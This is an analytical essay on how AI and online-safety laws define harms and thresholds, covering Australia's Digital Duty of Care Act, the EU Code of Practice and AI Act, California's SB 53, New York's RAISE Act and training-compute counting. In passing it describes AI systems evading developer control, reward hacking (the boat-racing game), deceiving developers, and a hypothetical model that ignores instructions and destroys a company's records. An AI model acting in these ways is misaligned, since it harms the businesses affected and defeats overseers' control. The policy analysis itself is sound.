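The list of harms largely determines what "safe" means. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) quotes the bill as aiming for an environment where Australians are "protected from seriously harmful material and conduct". Goel's *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) explains that the entries that apply to everyone include child sexual exploitation, explicit threats of violence and encouragement of terrorism. According to UA.News' *Australian government ready to remove minister’s discretionary powers*, the government has said that serious harm to adults is linked to existing criminal offences.

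The list for children is longer. The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids* reports that services must protect under-18s from pornography, bullying, content that glorifies crime and content that encourages eating disorders. The list also includes material that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality".

These entries vary widely in precision. Platforms already have legal definitions and detection tools for child abuse material, but "glorifies crime" could describe a gang's recruitment video or an ordinary heist film. In the draft, the same entry covered encouragement of "dangerous stunts or harmful practices". The final text of the Act, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, has the slightly narrower "seriously harmful practices".

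The September draft would have let the communications minister add to either list if satisfied that material "may cause serious harm" or, for the children's list, "may cause harm to children". Almost any material may cause harm to some child, so the children's test would have excluded very little. The minister would have had to seek advice from the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the law, but would not have had to follow it.

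The opposition objected in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft left the minister too much power over lawful speech. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that Parliament would be able to veto the minister's decisions, according to FBC News' *Choice, not censorship* (2026). The government nevertheless removed the power before introducing the bill on 15 October. HeadTopics' *Australians to gain right to sue social media companies* reports that the bill instead had a longer fixed list of harms, which included promoting gender-based violence and threatening to post intimate images without consent.

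The minister can still decide which services count as social media and which design features have "negative behavioural impacts". The draft named several such features, including recommendation systems and endless feeds, without requiring evidence that they had these effects on any particular service. According to HeadTopics, the constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey told the Senate inquiry that Parliament was giving up its responsibility unnecessarily by granting both remaining powers.

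It is harder to tell whether the list of harmful content is fully closed. The draft's list for children ended with a general clause covering anything "that could inflict serious harm to a child". The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) later discussed paragraphs (c), (d) and (f) of the children's list separately. In the draft, those paragraphs were hostile attitudes, the glorification of crime, and the general clause, so the clause may well have survived in some form. If it did, a company has to consider dangers the list doesn't name, although a court might read the clause as narrowly as Holmes read the vehicle statute.

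Britain is moving in the opposite direction, towards more ministerial power. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) describes proposed amendments that would let ministers rewrite large parts of that Act while limiting Parliament to a yes-or-no vote. The regulator, Ofcom, had said it lacked the power to deal with sexualised fake images made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, because of limits on how the Act applied to chatbots. The case for ministerial power is that a fixed list can leave a regulator unable to address a harm. The drawback is that a company building a product could not rely on today's list staying the same for the product's lifetime.

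### The chatbot amendment

Australia's Parliament showed that it could add an entry quickly without giving the power to a minister. A late amendment covers AI chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy with children. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* (2026) reports that Albanese gave a speech on the subject on 27 October and that the House of Representatives passed the bill the next day. But this speed left members little time to examine how the words would apply to real products.

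The entry names a behavior, simulated intimacy, rather than an injury. The behavior is a proxy for the underlying worry, which is that a child becomes dependent on a chatbot. A developer can search transcripts for declarations of love far more easily than it can measure dependence. But the proxy could include a homework chatbot that comforts a crying pupil and exclude an emotionally flat chatbot that keeps a child talking for six hours with points and rewards. Other parts of the Act, such as those on addictive design, might cover the second chatbot.

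China's 2026 rules describe the harm more directly. According to TechRadar, they forbid AI tools to "induce emotional dependence or addiction" or damage users' real relationships. Officials will find these effects harder to prove than a chatbot's use of affectionate language, but a developer cannot avoid the rule just by changing the chatbot's language. Companion chatbots from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had to be evaluated before becoming available again.

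An entry that protects only children also requires a developer to know which users are children. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 50,000 are under 18, and an age-estimation tool correctly flags 90% of the children but wrongly flags 10% of the adults. If the developer switches off affectionate conversation for everyone flagged, it will restrict 45,000 children and 95,000 adults, and miss 5,000 children. About two-thirds of the people restricted would be adults. These figures are invented, but adults outnumber children in the flagged group because they far outnumber them among users, and better age estimation would reduce the adults' share.

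### The free-speech objection

Removing the minister's power answered the complaint about who would define harmful speech, and critics then turned to the definitions themselves. The US ambassador, David Brat, said "vaguely defined 'harms'" and fines of up to 5% of global revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the law authoritarian and promised to repeal it. DIGI, which represents internet companies in Australia, said businesses still did not know how to comply. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) had made a similar complaint for ITIF, an American technology think tank, and warned that letting users sue would produce frivolous lawsuits.

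Communications Minister Anika Wells replied that the bill concerned "what platforms do", not what people say. The duty applies to a company's systems, but the Act defines many listed harms by what a post encourages or promotes, so a platform has to judge posts before it can tell whether its recommendation system spreads harmful ones.

The government gave a better answer in November, when it amended the definition of hostile attitudes to women. The entry now covers material that depicts hatred or the inferiority of women, or that promotes violence, abuse, exclusion or the denial of women's rights. Merely disagreeing with feminism or gender-equality policies is not a listed harm, according to HeadTopics' *Australia's Digital Duty of Care Bill Passes Senate*. Wells said that adults could still listen to "manosphere" podcasts, which discuss masculinity and often criticise feminism. That assurance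 depends on platforms separating adults from children. Caitlin McGrane of RMIT University, who was cautiously optimistic about the law, doubted that platforms could do this without collecting vast amounts of personal data or relying on unproven age checks.

The final Act is therefore less vague than many of its critics suggest, but its penalties still favour removal. In the September draft, the maximum penalty for breaching the duty of care was ten times that for lacking a proper complaints process, and Parliament later raised the duty-of-care penalty to a share of global revenue. A company that wrongly deletes a lawful post faces no comparable fine. The Senate committee's report also discusses "excluded material", treating public-health, public-interest and religious content separately. An exclusion relieves a platform of the duty to act on such content, but gives it no positive reason to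 keep a post it is unsure about. Making wrongful removals costly, as Fiala and Husovec did in their experiment, would be a more direct remedy.

A large maximum fine may have little effect if the authorities rarely use it, as with Germany's NetzDG. But Australian users will be able to sue platforms without waiting for the eSafety Commissioner, so the regulator cannot limit the pressure on platforms just by enforcing the law leniently.

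The Australian list also leaves out dangers that appear in other laws. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) said the September draft's risk-assessment requirement could conceivably extend to any risk, but that the narrow meaning of a safe environment made risks to democracy, media freedom and fundamental rights unlikely to count in practice. Those risks are central to the EU's Digital Services Act. The list mainly covers what users see and experience, not what an AI agent does to another company's computers, so it also fits the July attack on Hugging Face poorly.

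### Lists in AI law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives some content to the AI Act's vague term "systemic risk". Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, though following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance. It specifies four risks for the largest models:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
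- loss of human ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Developers that sign this part of the Code must assess all four listed risks. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They therefore cannot ignore a danger just because it is not listed, but they have more room to conclude that it is not serious.

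The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its list of risks, but the experts later removed it. Developers now have to examine it only if their own search identifies it as a systemic risk. The removal may have been sensible, since other parts of EU law deal with discrimination, but it shows how much the drafters of a short list can decide.

For the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the legislature named eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control, and listed particular uses within each, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of these areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. In judging the risk, the Commission must consider factors such as how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether those affected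 can avoid it, and whether the harm is reversible. The European Parliament or the Council of member states can veto an addition.

This test requires much more than Australia's September draft did, and gives companies some protection against sudden additions. The Commission cannot create a ninth area. If it considered companion chatbots high-risk, it would have to fit them into an existing area or ask the legislature to change the law. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided this does not lower the overall level of protection. Few laws provide for removal, so lists tend to accumulate entries that no longer matter.

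A listed use does not always trigger the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human. The provider must document this conclusion, and it cannot use the exception if the system profiles people. The exception reduces over-inclusion, but it lets the provider decide first whether the law applies, much as New York City's hiring law did with employers.

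Anthropic, a frontier developer, also used "enumerated" risks in its own 2026 draft bill. With such a list, developers know what they must assess, and a regulator can concentrate on a few severe dangers. But a developer that drafts the list also influences which dangers from its own products the law leaves out. Legislators considering such a list should therefore ask other experts which dangers they would add, and provide a way to add them later.

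### Adopting another body's list

A legislature can refer to an existing list instead of writing its own. For AI, the obvious candidate is the AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere published in 2024. They collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications and sorted them by cause and subject. By 2025 the repository had grown to more than 1,600 entries from 65 sources.

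| List | Who writes it | What admits an entry | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in Australia's Act | Parliament | No fixed test | New legislation |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, with public consultation | Expert judgement about systemic risk | Review at least every two years |
| High-risk uses in the EU AI Act | EU legislature, with additions by the Commission | Risk at least equal to that of existing entries | Commission decision, subject to veto |
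| AI Risk Repository | Researchers | Appearance in a published classification of AI risks | Updates by the researchers |

The repository is meant to show what people have written about AI risk, so its admission test suits research. It would be a poor basis for a legal duty, because a listed risk need not be likely or severe and many entries overlap. If a law required developers to assess all 1,600 entries and each assessment took two hours, the work would take 3,200 hours, or nearly two years for one person. Developers would spend much of that time explaining why some risks were minor. Regulators could more sensibly use the repository as a checklist when writing a shorter list.

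An outside body's purpose can differ from that of the law that relies on it. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list, which must include substances that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) identifies as causing cancer. IARC assesses whether a substance *can* cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at the levels people encounter. In 2015 it classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, and California added it to the list in 2017. The US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed that glyphosate was likely to cause cancer.

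Monsanto, which made glyphosate products, argued that California had unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to a foreign body by using that body's list to identify chemicals. A state appeals court rejected this in 2018, reasoning that the voters had made the basic policy choice. But in 2023 a federal appeals court held that the state could not force businesses to print a glyphosate warning, because the science was too disputed to justify it. The state could still use the list to identify chemicals.

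The California case is mainly about accountability. Voters can replace a legislature that lists the wrong harm, but they have no control over an international panel or a university research team. The researchers may also not want the responsibility. If adding an entry could cost companies millions, they will lobby over it, and the maintainers of a database that once recorded every reported risk may become more cautious about what they add.

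A lawmaker also has to choose which version of an outside list applies. US federal agencies that incorporate a publication into their rules adopt a particular edition, and later changes have no legal effect until the agency adopts them. This prevents outsiders from rewriting the law, but the list can become obsolete. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took over workplace limits for roughly 400 substances, mostly from a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists. The association kept revising its list. OSHA tried to update hundreds of its limits together in 1989, but a court threw out the update in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit separately. Many of the old limits are still in force.

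The same list had a problem with industry influence. Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem (1988) examined the association's records and found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting limits for 104 substances. For some of these substances, the documentation relied on such communications alone. Officials who adopted the list were therefore relying partly on evidence that neither they nor the public could examine.

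Frontier developers, which hold much of the relevant data, could similarly influence AI risk lists. A law could reduce this influence by requiring the outside body that keeps a list to publish its evidence and its members' financial interests. The law could also adopt a dated edition of the list and give the regulator a deadline for accepting or rejecting each update. This would avoid OSHA's long delay while still requiring the regulator to approve changes.

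### Replacing a listed chemical

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical used in plastics, can linings and the coating of till receipts. It can imitate the hormone oestrogen, and from about 2010 several governments banned it in babies' bottles. Manufacturers of "BPA-free" products often replaced it with similar chemicals, especially bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F. Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden (2015) reviewed 32 studies of these two substitutes, most of them laboratory tests on cells, and found that both were about as hormonally active as BPA.

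Receipts provide a clearer link between a particular rule and the switch. The EU limited BPA in receipt paper from January 2020, and the European Chemicals Agency found that use of paper coated with BPS roughly doubled between 2018 and 2019, as manufacturers prepared for the limit. Kristin Knox and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Americans' bodies, where BPA levels fell by 15% and BPS levels rose by 20% after California put BPA on the Proposition 65 list. The percentages have different baselines, so they do not show that total exposure rose. California's listing also may not explain all of the change, because shoppers across the country were avoiding BPA at the time.

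Whether the switch to BPS counts as gaming depends on how much danger remained. If a substitute does a fraction *r* of the harm of the original, replacing all of the original removes only 1 − *r* of the harm, even though the amount of the listed substance falls to zero. If *r* is 0.9, the switch removes only a tenth of the harm. Laboratory evidence suggests that *r* may be high for BPS, but nobody has measured it in people. Some manufacturers may also have believed that the substitute was safer, in which case they made a mistake rather than deliberately evading the law, though the public loses the benefit either way.

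The EU has responded by regulating related chemicals together. In December 2024 the European Commission adopted a ban on BPA in most food packaging and extended controls to other bisphenols that EU law classifies as having certain hazardous properties. Manufacturers now gain less by changing one part of a molecule, but a substitute still escapes these controls until the authorities classify it.

Companies also stop using listed chemicals before any ban. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, authorities put hazardous substances on a "candidate list" for possible later control. Listing does not ban a substance, but suppliers must tell business customers if a product contains more than 0.1% of it by weight. In a European Chemicals Agency survey published in 2020, companies named such listing among their main reasons for replacing substances. In interviews with 32 large manufacturers and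 retailers about Proposition 65, published in 2025, about four-fifths said they learned from the California list which chemicals to avoid, and most had also changed products sold outside the state.

Some of this is intended, since a candidate list is meant to encourage companies to find safer alternatives. Some may be over-compliance, because a company can avoid a substance everywhere even if only certain uses expose anyone to it. Neither study measured the harm avoided or the usefulness lost, so we cannot tell how much was over-compliance. The companies interviewed were willing to talk about their chemical policies, so they are probably more careful than average.

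The candidate list suggests that an AI regulator could influence developers by naming a danger before imposing duties about it. The effect might be weaker than it is for chemicals. A retailer can demand BPA-free bottles and test a sample, but a business that buys access to an AI model cannot easily test whether the model would deceive its operators.

### Designer drugs and analogue clauses

Drug dealers have a stronger motive than most manufacturers to evade lists, because their product's value comes from the effect that lawmakers want to prevent. In March 2011 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) listed five synthetic cannabinoids, chemicals that act on the same receptors in the brain as cannabis. Sellers switched to another, AM-2201, which Congress banned in 2012. Many then switched to XLR-11, which the DEA listed in 2013. The European Union's drugs agency was monitoring more than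 950 new psychoactive substances by the end of 2023.

Congress had tried to end this kind of pursuit with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. The Act treats an unlisted drug as a listed one if its chemical structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a drug on the strictest schedules and the seller intends people to consume it. Sellers responded by labelling packets "not for human consumption" or calling the contents bath salts.

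An analogue clause brings back much of the uncertainty that a list removes. Experts can disagree about whether two molecules are substantially similar, and one seller's conviction does not settle the question for the next seller. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to one drug, after hearing that scientists had no agreed way of judging structural similarity. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the seller knew the drug was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court thought this requirement reduced any problem of fair notice.

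Defining a whole chemical family in advance avoids some of these arguments. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily controlled all drugs whose structure differs from that of the opioid fentanyl in specified ways, and Congress made the control permanent in 2025. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that law enforcement encounters with these drugs fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. China controlled the same family in 2019, which may explain part of the fall.

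The definition closed one way around the list, but deaths involving synthetic opioids still rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, mostly because of illegally made fentanyl, which was already on the schedules. Some suppliers also turned to nitazenes, powerful opioids with a different structure. The family definition also hindered research, because scientists needed special permission to study any member of the family, including compounds that might be harmless or even useful against overdoses.

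Britain took the broadest approach in the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which banned the supply of any substance that affects the mind by stimulating or depressing the nervous system, with listed exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. The Act lists what is allowed, whereas such laws usually list what is banned. A Home Office review in 2018 found that open sale in shops had largely ended, although street dealers had taken over much of the supply and use remained a problem among prisoners and homeless people. Listing exceptions works tolerably for drugs because most legitimate products that alter the mind are familiar, but lawmakers could not list every legitimate use of a general-purpose AI model.

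An analogue clause for AI would more plausibly define similarity by effect. A duty about chatbots that simulate intimacy with children could extend to any design that produces a similar degree of dependence, whatever the chatbot says. Unless developers knew how officials measure dependence, the dispute in *Forbes* would recur. Developers can also change a product faster than a chemist can create a drug, sometimes by rewriting a model's instructions. But a frontier developer has a known address and keeps records of its changes, so a regulator with access to those records could find an evasive redesign more easily than police can trace a new drug.

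## Numerical thresholds: how they are chosen and how they go out of date

With a numerical threshold, a court can avoid the kind of argument that arose in *Forbes* over whether two molecules were similar. Lawmakers use numbers to determine who must obey a law (10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act), to define how much harm matters (50 deaths), and to limit what a company may do or sell, much as a speed limit restricts drivers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of lead in children's products, which American law caps at 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach.

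No frontier AI law in California, New York or the EU sets a maximum test score for models, for example by forbidding the release of a model that scores above a certain level on a test of weapons knowledge. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to define their own capability thresholds and describe them publicly. Most of the numbers in SB 53 that limit conduct are deadlines.

### The definitions in California and New York

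SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

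The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to causing more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
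- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's amended RAISE Act, printed in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats these definitions almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act differs in scope by exempting academic institutions and by applying only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

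| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, by presumption |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Same as California | No figure |
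| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who can change the figures | Legislature | Legislature | European Commission, subject to veto |

Policymakers chose these figures without measuring where danger begins. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ operations, more than any developer was then known to have used to train a model. Two months later, EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵, low enough to cover GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the order's figure and New York followed California. The harm thresholds changed during negotiations. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and New York's original act also used 100 people. Both states settled on more than 50,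 and neither statute explains why.

Unlike the other thresholds, the revenue figure reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its models. A laboratory that raises $2 billion from investors and sells nothing is not "large" under SB 53, even if it trains the most capable model in the world. It would still have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish a short report when it released a model. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state any summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

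### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

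Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but 38% of the American one. Austria's telecoms regulator reached the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

A second method multiplies the chips' running time by their speed. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for this model, and each chip performed roughly 400 trillion operations a second. That gives about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, some 17% more than the formula gives. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025), which include an annex on the calculation, accept either method and allow a 30% margin of error, so a model that its developer honestly estimates at 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could be over the threshold.

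The choice of *N* can matter far more than that. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ if *N* is 37 billion and 6.0 × 10²⁵ if *N* is 671 billion. The smaller figure is right, because the idle parameters require almost no arithmetic, but an official who used the total parameter count would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

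*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that ambiguities like these create loopholes, and proposes seven principles for closing them. It also aims to avoid discouraging responsible safety work. SB 53 appears to count the computing used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, since it includes all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer just under the threshold could therefore stay there by doing less of that training.

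### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability

Lawmakers chose compute because it had predicted capability well. Through the early 2020s, language models improved fairly smoothly as developers increased parameters, data and compute together. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the measure on this basis but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk, since some large models may pose little danger and some small ones a lot. It also warns that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

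Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the central rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2025 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in January 2027. Across the full range, it would take between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵. It is therefore uncertain whether that capability will by then be available below the EU's threshold, though it will be available well below California's.

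DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most measures in DeepSeek's own tests. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama, so the newer model needed less than a tenth as much.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, further weakens the link between a model's training compute and its ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. The distilled model solved 73% of the problems in a demanding mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, solved 47%. Much of the distilled model's ability came from the computing used for R1, which is not counted in the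 smaller model's total. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The amendment dropped that clause, and SB 53 never had one.

Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of capability with little computing. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3's main training run. An early version of R1 improved from 16% to over 70% on the same competition. But xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of the original training. A FLOP of reinforcement learning and a FLOP of ordinary training count equally in law, although they may add very different amounts of capability.

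The laws do not count computing at run time. A model can do better on a hard problem if it works through more steps or makes many attempts and picks the best. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles, and 88% with 172 times as much computing at run time and no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computing at run time. That hundredfold saving is illustrative rather than measured, but even a much smaller one would be enough to put a model below a threshold.

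*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that any measure of performance should include run-time compute. Run-time compute would be hard to add to a legal threshold, because a developer can't know before release how much of it customers will use on each question. New York's original act took a more practical approach, requiring developers to describe how they would test whether someone could make a model more dangerous by running it with more computing power. The amendment removed that requirement too.

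The combined effect may already have reached the leading products. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI has not published the total, but if the figure is about right, GPT-5 was above the EU's threshold and below California's, so SB 53 would not have treated it as a frontier model.

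### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* places compute thresholds in a longer history of laws built on proxies. Its central idea comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the course. The program instead learned to score more by circling forever and hitting the same targets. In the article's sense, a law is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the law's purpose.

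The article's best example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common, but they never caught on. The Act required royalties on devices that could copy "digital musical recordings", and defined that term to exclude anything stored on a computer hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the player because it copied music from hard drives. The judges accepted that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

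A proxy that covers too little does the most damage when someone has a reason to exploit it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit. The treaty did not cover these missiles, although they could strike the United States from space while avoiding its early warning radar. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979.

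Training compute has held up better as a legal criterion than the 1992 Act's definition of a musical recording. Developers still use enormous amounts of it for their most ambitious models, so a high threshold continues to catch some of what lawmakers had in mind. But legislators have left out run-time computing while developers are shifting more of their spending to it, much as Congress left out hard drives just before music moved onto them.

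*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and stating a law's purpose in its text. A stated purpose helps only where the words leave room for interpretation. A judge can consider why a park banned vehicles when deciding what counts as a "vehicle", but can't interpret a threshold of 10²⁶ to include 6.6 × 10²⁵.

### The case for keeping compute

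Compute has an advantage over every rival measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this "determination time". Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. If a law requires precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft, the developer has to know in advance that the law applies. The EU uses this advantage in its guidelines, under which a developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes.

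A high threshold also spares small developers, because training runs below it attract none of the extra duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts this among the main benefits of using compute. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. That costs about $139 million, so a university department or a new company will not reach the threshold by accident.

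Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, object that small models can cause harm when people use them in sensitive settings. This is a strong argument against compute thresholds in a law on hiring or medical software, but a weaker one against SB 53's, because that law deals with mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* raises the more relevant worry that developers will manage their compute totals instead of their risks. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in how regulators set thresholds, but its proposals for clearer counting rules and thresholds that adjust over time would help any regulator.

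Most defenders of compute thresholds want them only as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, and tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what happens next. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same position and adds that the law needs a way to update the figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* agrees that lawmakers should not use training compute alone. It generally advises matching the threshold to the law's purpose: company size to protect start-ups, test results to prevent misuse, and numbers of users to deal with widespread disruption. It also considers whether outsiders can check the measurement. Data centre operators could in principle check compute totals, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no authority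 has an independent technical means of verifying what developers report.

The EU's threshold works roughly as a filter. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can argue that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of business users. The California and New York laws make the number part of the definition of a covered model. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore outside those laws however dangerous it proves to be, and a developer above the threshold cannot gain an exemption by showing that its model is harmless.

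California's use of revenue as a second test also partly conflicts with the report its governor commissioned. The report considers generic tests of company size generally undesirable for AI, because small firms can build influential models and large firms in other industries may only be experimenting. SB 53 avoids the problem with large firms by requiring the compute test as well, but it doesn't solve the problem of small firms with influential models.

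### A serious incident below the harm figures

Suppose a customer gives a released frontier model a routine task. The model ignores its instructions, breaks into a logistics company's network and destroys its records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $40 million.

SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of four kinds of event. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the parameters that make it work) and loss of control, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which most naturally means an event that reaches the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer. The model in the example did not do this, so its developer probably has no duty to report. It was similarly unclear whether the Hugging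 Face attack had to be reported.

New York's definition is the same, so its shorter 72-hour deadline makes no difference here. The separate duty in both states to alert the authorities within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger to life doesn't help either, because it also applies only to critical safety incidents. The gap is even clearer when a thief has copied a frontier model's weights but not yet used them. The theft might be the most important security event of the year, but the first part of the definition does not apply without an injury.

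Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An accident at the developer might appear in one of these summaries, but the logistics company's loss came from a customer's use of the model. If the intruding model exposed personal data, data-breach laws could require a notice, though usually from the company that held the data. The logistics company could sue for negligence, and neither act prevents the developer from reporting voluntarily.

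In the EU, by contrast, developers of models with systemic risk must track and report "serious incidents", which the AI Act defines to include serious harm to property, with no minimum sum. Destroying $40 million of records would very probably qualify. The voluntary Code of Practice gives companies that sign it 15 days to report such harm and five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The lack of a minimum sum makes the duty less certain, because developers have to judge when damage to property is serious.

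The American figures are also less certain than they look. Suppose the attack had destroyed $200 million of data and cost the victim's customers $1.5 billion in lost sales. Both states' laws exclude falls in share value, but neither makes clear whether lost sales are "damage to, or loss of, property". If one model carried out twenty attacks costing $80 million each, a court would also have to decide whether they were a "single incident". A developer assessing risk in advance has to judge whether harm on this scale is "foreseeable and material", which is as open a question as what care is reasonable.

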